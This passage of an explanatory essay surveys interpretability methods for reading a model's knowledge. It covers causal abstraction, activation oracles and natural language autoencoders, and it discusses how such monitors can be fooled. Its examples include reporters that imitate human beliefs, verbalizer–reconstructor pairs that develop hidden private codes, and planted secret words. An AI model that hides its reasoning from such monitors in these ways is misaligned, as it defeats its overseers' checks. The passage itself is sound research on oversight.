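The newest methods use similar ideas. *MechELK* (2026) searches for the parts of a network that carry knowledge, tests whether they affect its output, and then amplifies them. It reports success in 78.3% of cases where the model's own answer was wrong or evasive. To interpret that figure, a checker would also need to know how often the method "finds" knowledge the model doesn't have. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the main one leaves out. This persona has direct access to the model's internal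 states, but it is also trained and could learn to report what its trainers expect.

### Extending a mapping from safe cases to all others

These experiments all extend a mapping from cases people can label to some they can't. In *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles considered what would follow if an automatic method were guaranteed to do this. Their argument concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set C of cases in which it has a definite answer. People can answer it perfectly in a smaller *easy set* E, which might contain the plans that use only one of the vault's actuators.

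They require the method, which has access only to answers from E, to produce a reporter that is both *conservative* and *helpful*. A conservative reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". A helpful reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside E. Without the second requirement, a reporter that always answers "no" would qualify.

Suppose the reporter answers "yes" for a plan that uses two actuators. Since the reporter is conservative, the answer must be right, so people can add the plan to the easy set without checking it. They then train a new predictor on a different prediction task and apply the method to the larger set, which gives them at least one more case. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when it has identified every "yes" in C, so a finite set of easy answers would be enough to produce a reporter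 that is right about everything.

Flint and colleagues doubt that this is possible, because people's concepts change when they meet something new, in ways that depend on what they care about. In a reply to a reader, Flint describes a surgeon who turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but the dog starves, because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. Someone who asked only "Is the dog healthy?" would not want the answer "yes". A diamond turned into its mirror image is still the diamond, and a dog that has merely turned round is still healthy. To get all of these right, the method would have to know what people value in dogs and diamonds, which nobody has told it. They argue that a method that stops before it reaches the strange cases has the same problem, because recognising which cases are strange also requires knowing what people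 value.

Flint and colleagues say they have no formal proof of impossibility. They also have not shown that the repeated process converges. Each round might add less than the one before, so the process might never reach the hard cases. One reader objected that the argument assumes its conclusion. If C contains cases where the meaning of the question is unclear, there was never much reason to expect a suitable predictor for every larger easy set. If C excludes them, a reporter that is right about all the others is less surprising, and it need not contain any information about mirror-image dogs.

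The vault's central case seems to fall on the harmless side of that line. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, people can't see that it is gone, but the meaning of "gone" is still clear. Another reader suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in the unclear cases and still be useful for planning. In his reply about the mirror-image dog, Flint had granted that it would be good for a system to refuse when a concept has been stretched too far, but he thought such a system would be hard to build without knowing a lot about what people value. A system that refused everything unfamiliar might need little knowledge of human values, but it would also refuse most of the cases people want a translator for.

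The guarantee is also stronger than any test could support. Passing on 300 cases bounds a mapping's error rate at about 1%, not zero. If people add cases one at a time and each addition has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 additions are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After the first mistake the guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes error-free training data. Flint and colleagues suspect that a considerably weaker guarantee would still allow the process to run, but they haven't shown this. Their argument therefore applies to methods that come with a proof, and it leaves open whether a statistically tested mapping can reach a little beyond the cases people know.

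They also don't rule out that people could learn a model's concepts themselves by studying it piece by piece, instead of using a machine to extend the concepts they already have.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts

Chess offers a test of whether people can check concepts they could not have produced. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that chess players did not have. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how they searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that represent concepts. According to the journal's significance statement, reprinted in the blog post *Humans learn new chess concepts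 from AlphaZero* (2025), the method finds concepts that are both new and teachable.

The researchers then picked positions that involved a concept and used them to teach four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an account on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. The grandmasters tried to solve some positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions that involved the same concepts.

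The study tested the grandmasters on new positions, which makes it a held-out test of what they learned. It doesn't test a translation, because they learned the concepts from examples and nobody had to put them into words. With only four players, practice with this type of puzzle could explain part of the gain. The researchers had also kept only teachable concepts, so the grandmasters' success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts no pupil could learn.

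Chess also makes it easy to tell whether a pupil has learned the right thing. Anyone can compare the pupil's moves with AlphaZero's and, if they doubt AlphaZero's, play on and see who wins. The people guarding the vault could learn a predictor's concept of tampering from examples too, but they would have to trust some other check to know which of their later judgements were right.

Familiar concepts may also be hard to find in the parts of a network that matter most. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may use concepts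 of their own, or they may still represent the human ones in a form that their method could not detect.

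## Interventions on the network and limits on the mapping

A checker can use held-out predictions to test a translator's answers. A checker who can also change the predictor's activations can test the mapping that produced those answers. If certain activations represent the diamond's location, changing them should change whatever the predictor computes from that location and nothing else.

The theory behind this test is called *causal abstraction*. The checker writes down a human-readable algorithm with named intermediate values and proposes which activations carry each value. They run the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Partway through the base run, they overwrite the proposed activations with those from the source run and let the network finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

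This swap is an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps that give matching outputs is the *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA). A probe can detect information that the network never uses, but a swap seems to avoid that problem because it affects the output only if later parts of the network respond to it.

### A worked case: "A and B"

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their network takes two inputs, A and B, each of which is 1 (true) or 0 (false). It computes two activations,

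h₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B and h₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

| State | A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The algorithm stores A, stores B and returns "A and B". Suppose the checker guesses that h₁ carries A and h₂ carries B. They take state 2 as the base and state 4 as the source, and swap the value of A. In the algorithm, A becomes 1 and B is already 1, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the output is "false" and the guess is wrong, even though the network answers all four questions correctly. There are 32 possible swaps (four bases, four sources and two activations). The network and the algorithm give the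 same output for 30 of them, an IIA of 94%.

The network does represent A and B separately, but each activation mixes the two. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals A, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals B. If the checker swaps the first combination and converts the result back into h₁ and h₂, the same test gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as it should be. With this method, all 32 swaps match.

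The function that turns the activations into these combinations is called an *alignment map*. Here it is a rotation by 20 degrees. Geiger and Wu's method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation so that as many swaps as possible match.

They also used it on a network that receives four items and decides whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". They found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that works out the two equalities separately. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, they again reached 100% for a variable representing the relation between two words, such as "dog implies mammal". On closer inspection, the activations held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. They had found activations that mattered, but the perfect score did not establish which concept those activations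 represented.

In the vault, a checker could swap the activations for the diamond's location between an ordinary day and a clumsy theft, and see whether the predicted footage changes. But if a theft leaves no trace, the human algorithm predicts the same footage whether or not the diamond is there, so a swap that has no effect on the footage would pass. The checker must also know where the diamond is in both scenarios to work out what the algorithm should predict, so the test only covers scenarios that people can label.

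### A map that fits any algorithm

The alignment map has to be reversible, because the checker converts the altered values back into activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation or to be simple.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Most of the proof's assumptions are mild for language models. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and every possible output must be reachable from some setting of each layer's activations. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, with a spare neuron in each layer.

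The "A and B" network shows how the proof works. Another algorithm for the same task first computes E, whether A and B are equal, and then returns "E and A". This algorithm always gives the right answer, but the network only adds up multiples of its inputs and never computes E.

An unrestricted map can still get a perfect score. Suppose it gives state 1 the coordinates (1, 1), state 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate identifies the input, so the first one determines the value of E. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, so with state 1 as the source and state 3 as the base, the result is (1, 3).

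The pair (1, 3) never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can convert it back into any activations that it hasn't used elsewhere. The algorithm requires the answer "true" for this pair, because E is true in state 1 and A is 1 in state 3. The map therefore converts the pair into h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 5, which makes the network answer "true". Of the twelve such mixed pairs, three require "true" and nine require "false". Once the map has sent each pair to a different point where the network gives the required answer, the IIA is 100%.

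In this example, the map itself carried out the algorithm. It distinguished the two inputs, computed the right output for each and assigned activations that force that output. The general proof uses the same method for infinitely many inputs. Unused activations never run out, because there are uncountably many settings and only countably many mixed combinations.

A linear map, which can only add up multiples of the activations, cannot do this. Its effect on the sum h₁ + h₂ when states are swapped depends linearly on the difference between source and base. With state 3 as the base, the sum starts at 1.28, and the algorithm requires "true" when either state 1 or state 4 is the source, so each of those swaps must add more than 0.52. But state 2 differs from state 3 by the sum of the differences for states 1 and 4, so swapping in state 2 would add more than 1.04 and also give "true", where the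 algorithm requires "false". Restricting the checker to linear maps therefore lets the test reject this wrong algorithm.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps that were themselves small, reversible neural networks. On the task with two equalities, these maps reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't apply to those networks, because they don't solve the task.

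The researchers got a stronger result with language models. In their task, two people appear in a sentence, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm picks a name by checking whether the names appear in the same order the second time. Among models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. With random weights, models of every size reached 100%.

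The size of the map needed to score well was more informative than the best score. The largest model became competent around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model represents the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify this formally.

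These scores came from sentences that the maps had not seen in training. The researchers leave open why the maps generalised, but a powerful map probably learns the task itself. A network with random weights scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, and the maps had a million practice swaps from which to learn to recover the order of the names. A map that has learned a rule can apply it to new sentences of the same kind. A good score on unseen sentences therefore doesn't show that the network was following the algorithm.

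A harder held-out test did distinguish the trained network from the one with random weights. The original test sentences were new, but they reused names from the training sentences. With entirely different names, no map worked on the model with random weights, while on the trained model the complex map still scored 100% and the linear one scored reasonably well. Someone checking a mapping in the vault can test it on more ordinary days, which are like new sentences with familiar names. They can't run the harder test, because the cases that correspond to new names are thefts that leave no trace, and nobody can label those.

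Training doesn't always find the map that the theorem guarantees, either. One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item, scored about 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers cut the training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the complex map scored over 99% on those 1,000, presumably by memorising them.

### What to fix before the test

A proposer who can switch to a more powerful map after each failure will eventually find one that passes the test, so the checker has to decide in advance which maps to allow.

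Linear maps are the usual choice. Sutter and colleagues tested them on small networks trained to follow one of two algorithms for the same logical task, so the right answer was known. At the layer trained to hold the algorithm's variables, a linear map scored perfectly for the algorithm the network used and about 75% or 65% for the other, depending on which algorithm the network had been trained to follow. With more complex maps, the difference between the two algorithms nearly disappeared.

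Networks don't represent everything linearly. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A checker who accepts only linear maps may reject a correct translation of such a concept, but accepting more complex maps makes it easier for a wrong translation to pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks and recommend deciding case by case.

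A checker can state the largest map they will accept and also report the scores of smaller maps, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on the map. They can also train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map scores 100% on the random network, a score of 100% on the real network is no evidence for the translation.

However, the random baseline does not rule out a mapping that reads what people believe. A capable predictor may represent those beliefs and a random network will not, so such a mapping could easily beat the baseline.

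Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linearity is not enough either. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and connect it to nothing, so it cannot affect any output. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

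Suppose the model writes "are" when an activation n is above 0, and n is −0.5 for a singular subject. The unconnected neuron g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The alignment map uses the direction halfway between n and g. The base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, so n is −0.5 in both and only g differs. Swapping the source's value along this direction into the base raises both n and g by 1, so n becomes 0.5 and the model writes "are". The output changes because the swap transfers part of the difference in g, which the model never uses, to n, which it does use.

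A checker could catch this case by noticing that the unaltered model writes "the woman is". That would not help if all the women in the test sentences were in plural subjects and all the men in singular ones, because gender and number would then predict the same verbs. The researchers also trained linear maps on real language models and found such *parasite features* in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

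*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when two networks with similar architectures match up to a linear map and a shift in adjacent layers, their individual activations must also match one to one, apart from order and scale. This holds if the task is hard enough and the networks really use their nonlinear parts. The result only relates two networks to each other, so it doesn't give the activations human meanings. But it suggests that networks may have less freedom than an arbitrary linear map allows, and that some ways of dividing up a network's state are more natural than others.

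Philosophers encountered a version of the theorem's problem long before neural networks became capable. If a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping matches its states to the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program. John Searle claimed that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to run an algorithm. They accept that loose rules about mappings would allow too many claims about what a system represents, and suggest approaching the problem through generalisation and prediction. The test with new names fits that approach, since the map for the random network couldn't predict anything about names it wasn't trained on.

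### Rival translations and cheap truth

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation between human languages has a similar problem. In his example, a linguist is studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because both are present whenever a rabbit is.

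The linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means rabbits or rabbit parts by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one. The question uses the speaker's expression for "the same", which a translator who takes "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts can translate as "belongs with". Quine claimed more generally that people could write rival translation manuals that each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet conflict with one another. He thought no further fact would make one of them right.

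Someone who studies a neural network can change its internal state and see what happens, which Quine's linguist couldn't do with a speaker. The 2025 theorem shows that this doesn't rule out rival translations. But the rival translations in the theorem can be extremely complicated, so a limit on complexity could exclude them, while Quine's are nearly as simple as the ordinary translation.

Many of Quine's rival translations are also harmless. Wherever there is a diamond there are undetached diamond parts, so "diamond" and "undetached diamond parts" give the same answer about the pedestal. A checker should worry about rivals that fit the same evidence but give different answers, such as "diamond" and "thing that people would take for a diamond." Unlike in Quine's cases, the predictor may represent the difference between these two, so there can be a fact about which translation is right.

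Logicians have a more technical reason to distrust a translation that makes every sentence true. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, which assigns an object to each name and a relation to each verb. Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that any consistent set of sentences in the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" is true under some interpretation. So if a network has enough parts to serve as the objects, a reporter can probably find an interpretation of its activations that makes the teacher's answers true.

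Suppose the teacher says, "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The camera is not on the pedestal". The reporter can interpret "diamond" as activation 12, "camera" as activation 31, "pedestal" as activation 40, and "is on" as a relation that holds only between 12 and 40. Both sentences are then true of the network. Had the teacher said the opposite, the reporter could have interpreted "is on" as a relation that holds only between 31 and 40. It is easy to make sentences true in this way because the reporter chooses the interpretation after seeing the answers.

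Such a reporter could work out what a person would say and then build an interpretation under which it is true. Its answers would match a human simulator's, although each answer would count as an honest translation under the interpretation built for it. The teacher's mistakes would favour both reporters in the same way.

The checker can require the proposer to define "diamond" and "is on" before hearing the questions, and to keep those definitions in every scenario. This stops a reporter from building a new interpretation for each answer. It doesn't rule out a single fixed interpretation that fits all the labelled cases but is wrong.

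### Concepts that must be translatable

The restrictions so far apply to the map, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about when a translation must exist puts conditions on the concept. The concept must be *redundant*, like the temperature of a gas, so that one can learn it from either of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem also requires the AI model's hidden variable M to account for everything the two parts have in common, so that once M is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

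The proof starts by fixing M at some value, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The concept's value as read from X₁ is then independent of its value as read from X₂. These two values are the same, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so each value of M determines the concept's value.

For example, a bag contains two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 2,000 times. X₁ is the first thousand tosses and X₂ the second thousand. Either batch alone is enough to identify the kind of coin almost with certainty. So any hidden variable that explains the correlation between the batches, however strange, must distinguish the two kinds. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds under small departures from the exact conditions.

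The guarantee fails with only two tosses. A model could use the result of the first toss as its hidden variable. This would account for everything the two tosses have in common, because once the first toss is known, there is nothing left to learn about it. But one toss isn't enough to recover the kind of coin.

To apply the theorem, a checker has to confirm that the predictor and the people make the same predictions about the chosen parts of the world, and that each part is enough to determine the human concept. The checker also has to find M in the network and test whether, with M fixed, the forecast for one part still changes with information about the other.

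Normally, the weight on the pedestal and the camera picture each show whether the diamond is in the vault, but neither does if a perfect fake of the same weight has taken its place. The atoms in either half of the stone alone would still show whether it is a diamond, so the concept could meet the redundancy condition through parts of the world that nobody measures.

The requirement of equal predictions is harder to satisfy, because people want a translator when the predictor knows more than they do. In the example of the strange correlations, the predictor gave tampering a 49% chance, while people gave it 1%. The theorem may therefore apply to ordinary diamonds but not to the scenarios that matter most.

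Where the conditions do hold, they also determine which function is right, at least for values of M that can occur. A checker can fill in the function by recording M and the concept together in labelled scenarios. But a new kind of theft might give M a value that no labelled scenario produced. That value would have a right translation, which the checker would still have to find.

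## Turning activations into sentences and back

An alignment map can only return values for variables that somebody has named. A *verbalizer* is a language model that turns another model's activations into sentences, so a checker can ask it open questions or read what it writes. In the vault example, it would be a reporter made from a whole language model. It can express far more than a linear map, but it may answer from its own knowledge of the world rather than from the activations.

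To use a verbalizer, researchers run the *target model*, the model they want to understand, on some text and copy its activations from a middle layer. They give the verbalizer a prompt that contains a question and a placeholder, and insert the activations at the placeholder. The verbalizer then writes an answer, as it would for an ordinary prompt.

An early method, Patchscopes, inserts the activations for a single word or word fragment into a language model with no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer on questions about activations and gives it the activations for the whole text.

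### Could it have answered from the text?

The obvious control is to give a model the text and the question but no activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this control on a task that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. The questions ask for facts about something in the text, such as the currency of the United States. These are the average shares of correct answers over six kinds of question, for two models with about 8 billion parameters:

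| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The tie on Llama 3 shows that this task can't reveal whether a verbalizer has learned anything about the target model beyond the text that model was reading. A verbalizer could recover the words "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" itself. The tie doesn't prove that LIT ignored the activations.

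To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which answered the questions without seeing any activations. Its answers also averaged 0.64 when the text was reconstructed from the activations for the whole text. Reconstructions from the activations for a single word were worse, but the method still matched Patchscopes on about half of the question types.

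A verbalizer that works this way resembles a human simulator, because it takes only the evidence from the target and draws its own conclusions.

To separate what the target model knew from what the verbalizer knew, Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the target on their biographies. When the details suited the names, LIT named the right country for 72% of people, and the text-only control scored 36%, since a name often suggests a country. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. The verbalizers scored higher against the original details than against the shuffled ones that the target had learned. When the details were invented too, every method scored zero.

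Then they reversed the roles and taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful translator would have scored zero. LIT gave the invented favourite food 45% of the time and the invented country 12% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. But even the lucky guesses came from the verbalizer, because the target had not been taught the facts.

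The zeros in the earlier version are weaker evidence because the activations may not hold the facts in a form that is easy to read. In a related test, a linear probe recovered only 18% to 38% of the facts. That can't explain the answers about people the target knew nothing about.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers, which they called activation oracles, on a more varied set of about a million examples. Some examples were questions about hidden instructions to the target model, some were yes-or-no classifications, and in others the verbalizer had to predict the words just before or after the activations.

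The researchers tried the oracles on models with planted facts, including the Taboo models, which hint at a secret word but never say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. They also tested planted facts about invented people, using details that didn't suit the names. The oracle had trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have learned these facts, and the text gave only a name. It was right about 14% of the time on the openly available models, compared with about 5% without training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. At least some of the right answers must therefore have come from the activations. But most answers were wrong, and the oracles often answered with little basis because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

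*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that, on unfamiliar problems, the released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved false and confidently invented details when pushed to be specific. The paper attributes many of their apparent successes to *text inversion*, recovering the words near the activation and paraphrasing them. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting such words.

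A test that checks only whether descriptions are true can be passed with vague ones, such as "the model is processing text", which is always true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proposes scoring how much a description rules out, as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations for which it is true. In base 2, a description true of every activation scores 0, one true of half of them scores 1, and one true of one in a thousand scores about 10. A checker would want a translator's descriptions to be both true and high-scoring.

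In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix all three problems, mostly by changing the training questions. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This and other changes raised the oracle's average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and say oracles hallucinate frequently.

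Their benchmark tests directly for text inversion by taking activations from the same words in two different contexts and checking whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers those words would give the same answer both times, but one that recovers the earlier context from the activations could still pass.

They also filtered out guesses by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the Taboo task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without the filter. With the filter, it answered only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were right. For 1,000 questions, that means 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. Agreement shows that the oracle answers consistently, and on this task consistent answers were usually right. A human simulator would also answer consistently,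 so the filter might do nothing against it.

Bauer and colleagues report in a footnote that a model trained on the same task, but given the preceding text instead of the activations, did about as well as the oracle. They ran this control only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held on all tasks, they say, oracles would still help people study what a particular activation contains or audit a different model, but they would be no more useful for monitoring than a model given the text.

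Other researchers have since added controls. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes prompts unrelated to the model's secret word, such as "What is 15 times 27?". If an oracle can name the word from activations recorded on these prompts, the paper treats that as a sign of bias or fabrication. That seems right if the word is absent from those activations, but training a model on one secret may leave traces of it even there.

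*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the verbalizer into two models. One turns an activation back into text without the question as input, and the other answers the question from that text alone. This prevents the question from suggesting an answer, and a checker can compare the reconstructed text with the original. But if the target model has inferred something that isn't in the original text, the answer can reflect it only if the reconstruction includes it.

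### A round trip through English

To train an oracle to answer questions, people need questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't need known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* is made from two copies of the target model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other, the *reconstructor*, sees only z and produces an activation ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, so no one has to say what h means.

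The researchers score the round trip by the *fraction of variance explained*,

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions can score about 0.7 and still be wrong about the one fact people care about. Suppose the activations record whether the diamond is in the vault along a single direction, as +1 or −1, and the total variance over all directions is 1,000. If every description is wrong about the diamond, the reconstruction is off by 2 in that direction, which adds 2² = 4 to the squared error. The score then falls from 0.700 to 0.696.

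### If both halves swap red and green

Even a perfect reconstruction score would not show that the descriptions are true. Let V(h) be the verbalizer's description of an activation h, R the reconstructor, and s a function that swaps the words "red" and "green" in any text. Suppose we replace V(h) with s(V(h)) and have the new reconstructor apply s before R. The round trip becomes R(s(s(V(h)))), which equals R(V(h)) because swapping twice restores the original text. Every activation gets the same reconstruction as before, but descriptions that correctly said "red" now wrongly say "green".

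The same argument applies to swapping "safe" and "stolen". A checker could notice swapped colours by looking at the text the target was reading, but could not detect this swap from footage of a theft that leaves no trace.

Several features of the training make such a code unlikely to develop. Both halves start out knowing English. Before the joint training, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize many texts. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries, so both halves begin by using "red" for red. If only one half then adopted the swap, reconstruction would get worse and training would push that half back. The researchers also added a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's output close to that of a reference model.

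In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce a hidden code, although they haven't seen this in their main runs.

Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, though, with instructions to describe what a language model reading it must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating an observer's guesses, much as a human simulator does. Joint training can correct guesses that don't match the activations, but only as far as doing so improves the reconstruction. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

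To look for codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points, keeping the meaning the same, then gave the results to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on word order or exact wording. The French translation would also expose a code in which only the English word "red" meant green, because "rouge" would not be read as green. But if the reconstructor had learned to treat any mention of red, in any language, as green, the rewritten descriptions would work just as well as the originals.

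A reconstructor that was not trained with this verbalizer is a better test. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used one on small autoencoders in a synthetic world, where a fixed template generated every text and the truth was known exactly. He changed one claim in a description at a time and called the claim *grounded* if the change made the reconstruction worse. In all five runs of ordinary training, the verbalizer and its original reconstructor developed private codes, which were false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, 53% to 89% of claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded with both.

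The independent reconstructor would also expose a swap of red and green. But it has to learn what descriptions mean from correctly described examples, and people can't supply those for a concept they don't have.

Dingeto's remedy is to add small predictors while training the target model, so that chosen content stays easy for a probe to read, and then to check the verbalizer's claims against a probe. When he simulated an adversary that inserted false claims into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored a true claim above a false one about 95% of the time. Without his training method, it did so 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The remedy works only for content that somebody has chosen in advance and can label.

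### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in the descriptions, and the rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. In one case, the target's input was the first line of a couplet about a carrot, and the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations.

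They then tested whether the reconstructor could be used to identify true claims. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results varied so much that they call it only a weak check on any single claim. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, and the researchers give them more weight. All these findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody can check claims about the model's own reasoning in the same way, so there is no measured error rate for the claims a checker most needs.

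In an independent audit of a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, Dingeto found the reconstruction score even less sensitive to details. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance, but only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims he tested were grounded. He treats the 2% as a lower bound, because his test often missed information he knew was present. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected the score, but hiding the content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the gist. Dingeto thinks this autoencoder had not developed a code, and that most of the missing details were not in the activations.

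Denamganaï used a released reconstructor as a stand-in for a human judge. Given an activation, its description, and the description of a different activation, the reconstructor chose the correct description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly 60.2% of the time. With 35 pairs and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is barely distinguishable from guessing. A human judge would probably do worse, because the reconstructor can compare its output with the real activation.

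One weakness of the experiment is that it counts the verbalizer's original description as the true one. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it, which would pull the score towards 50%. Still, the result fits the training objective, which never requires a description to rule anything out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general argument that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

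### What the descriptions reveal in audits

The best evidence for claims about a model's reasoning comes from outside the round trip. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that its training data contained prompts translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and later found such data. The training data might not have supported their guess, just as the tripod tablet might not have supported the decipherment of Linear B.

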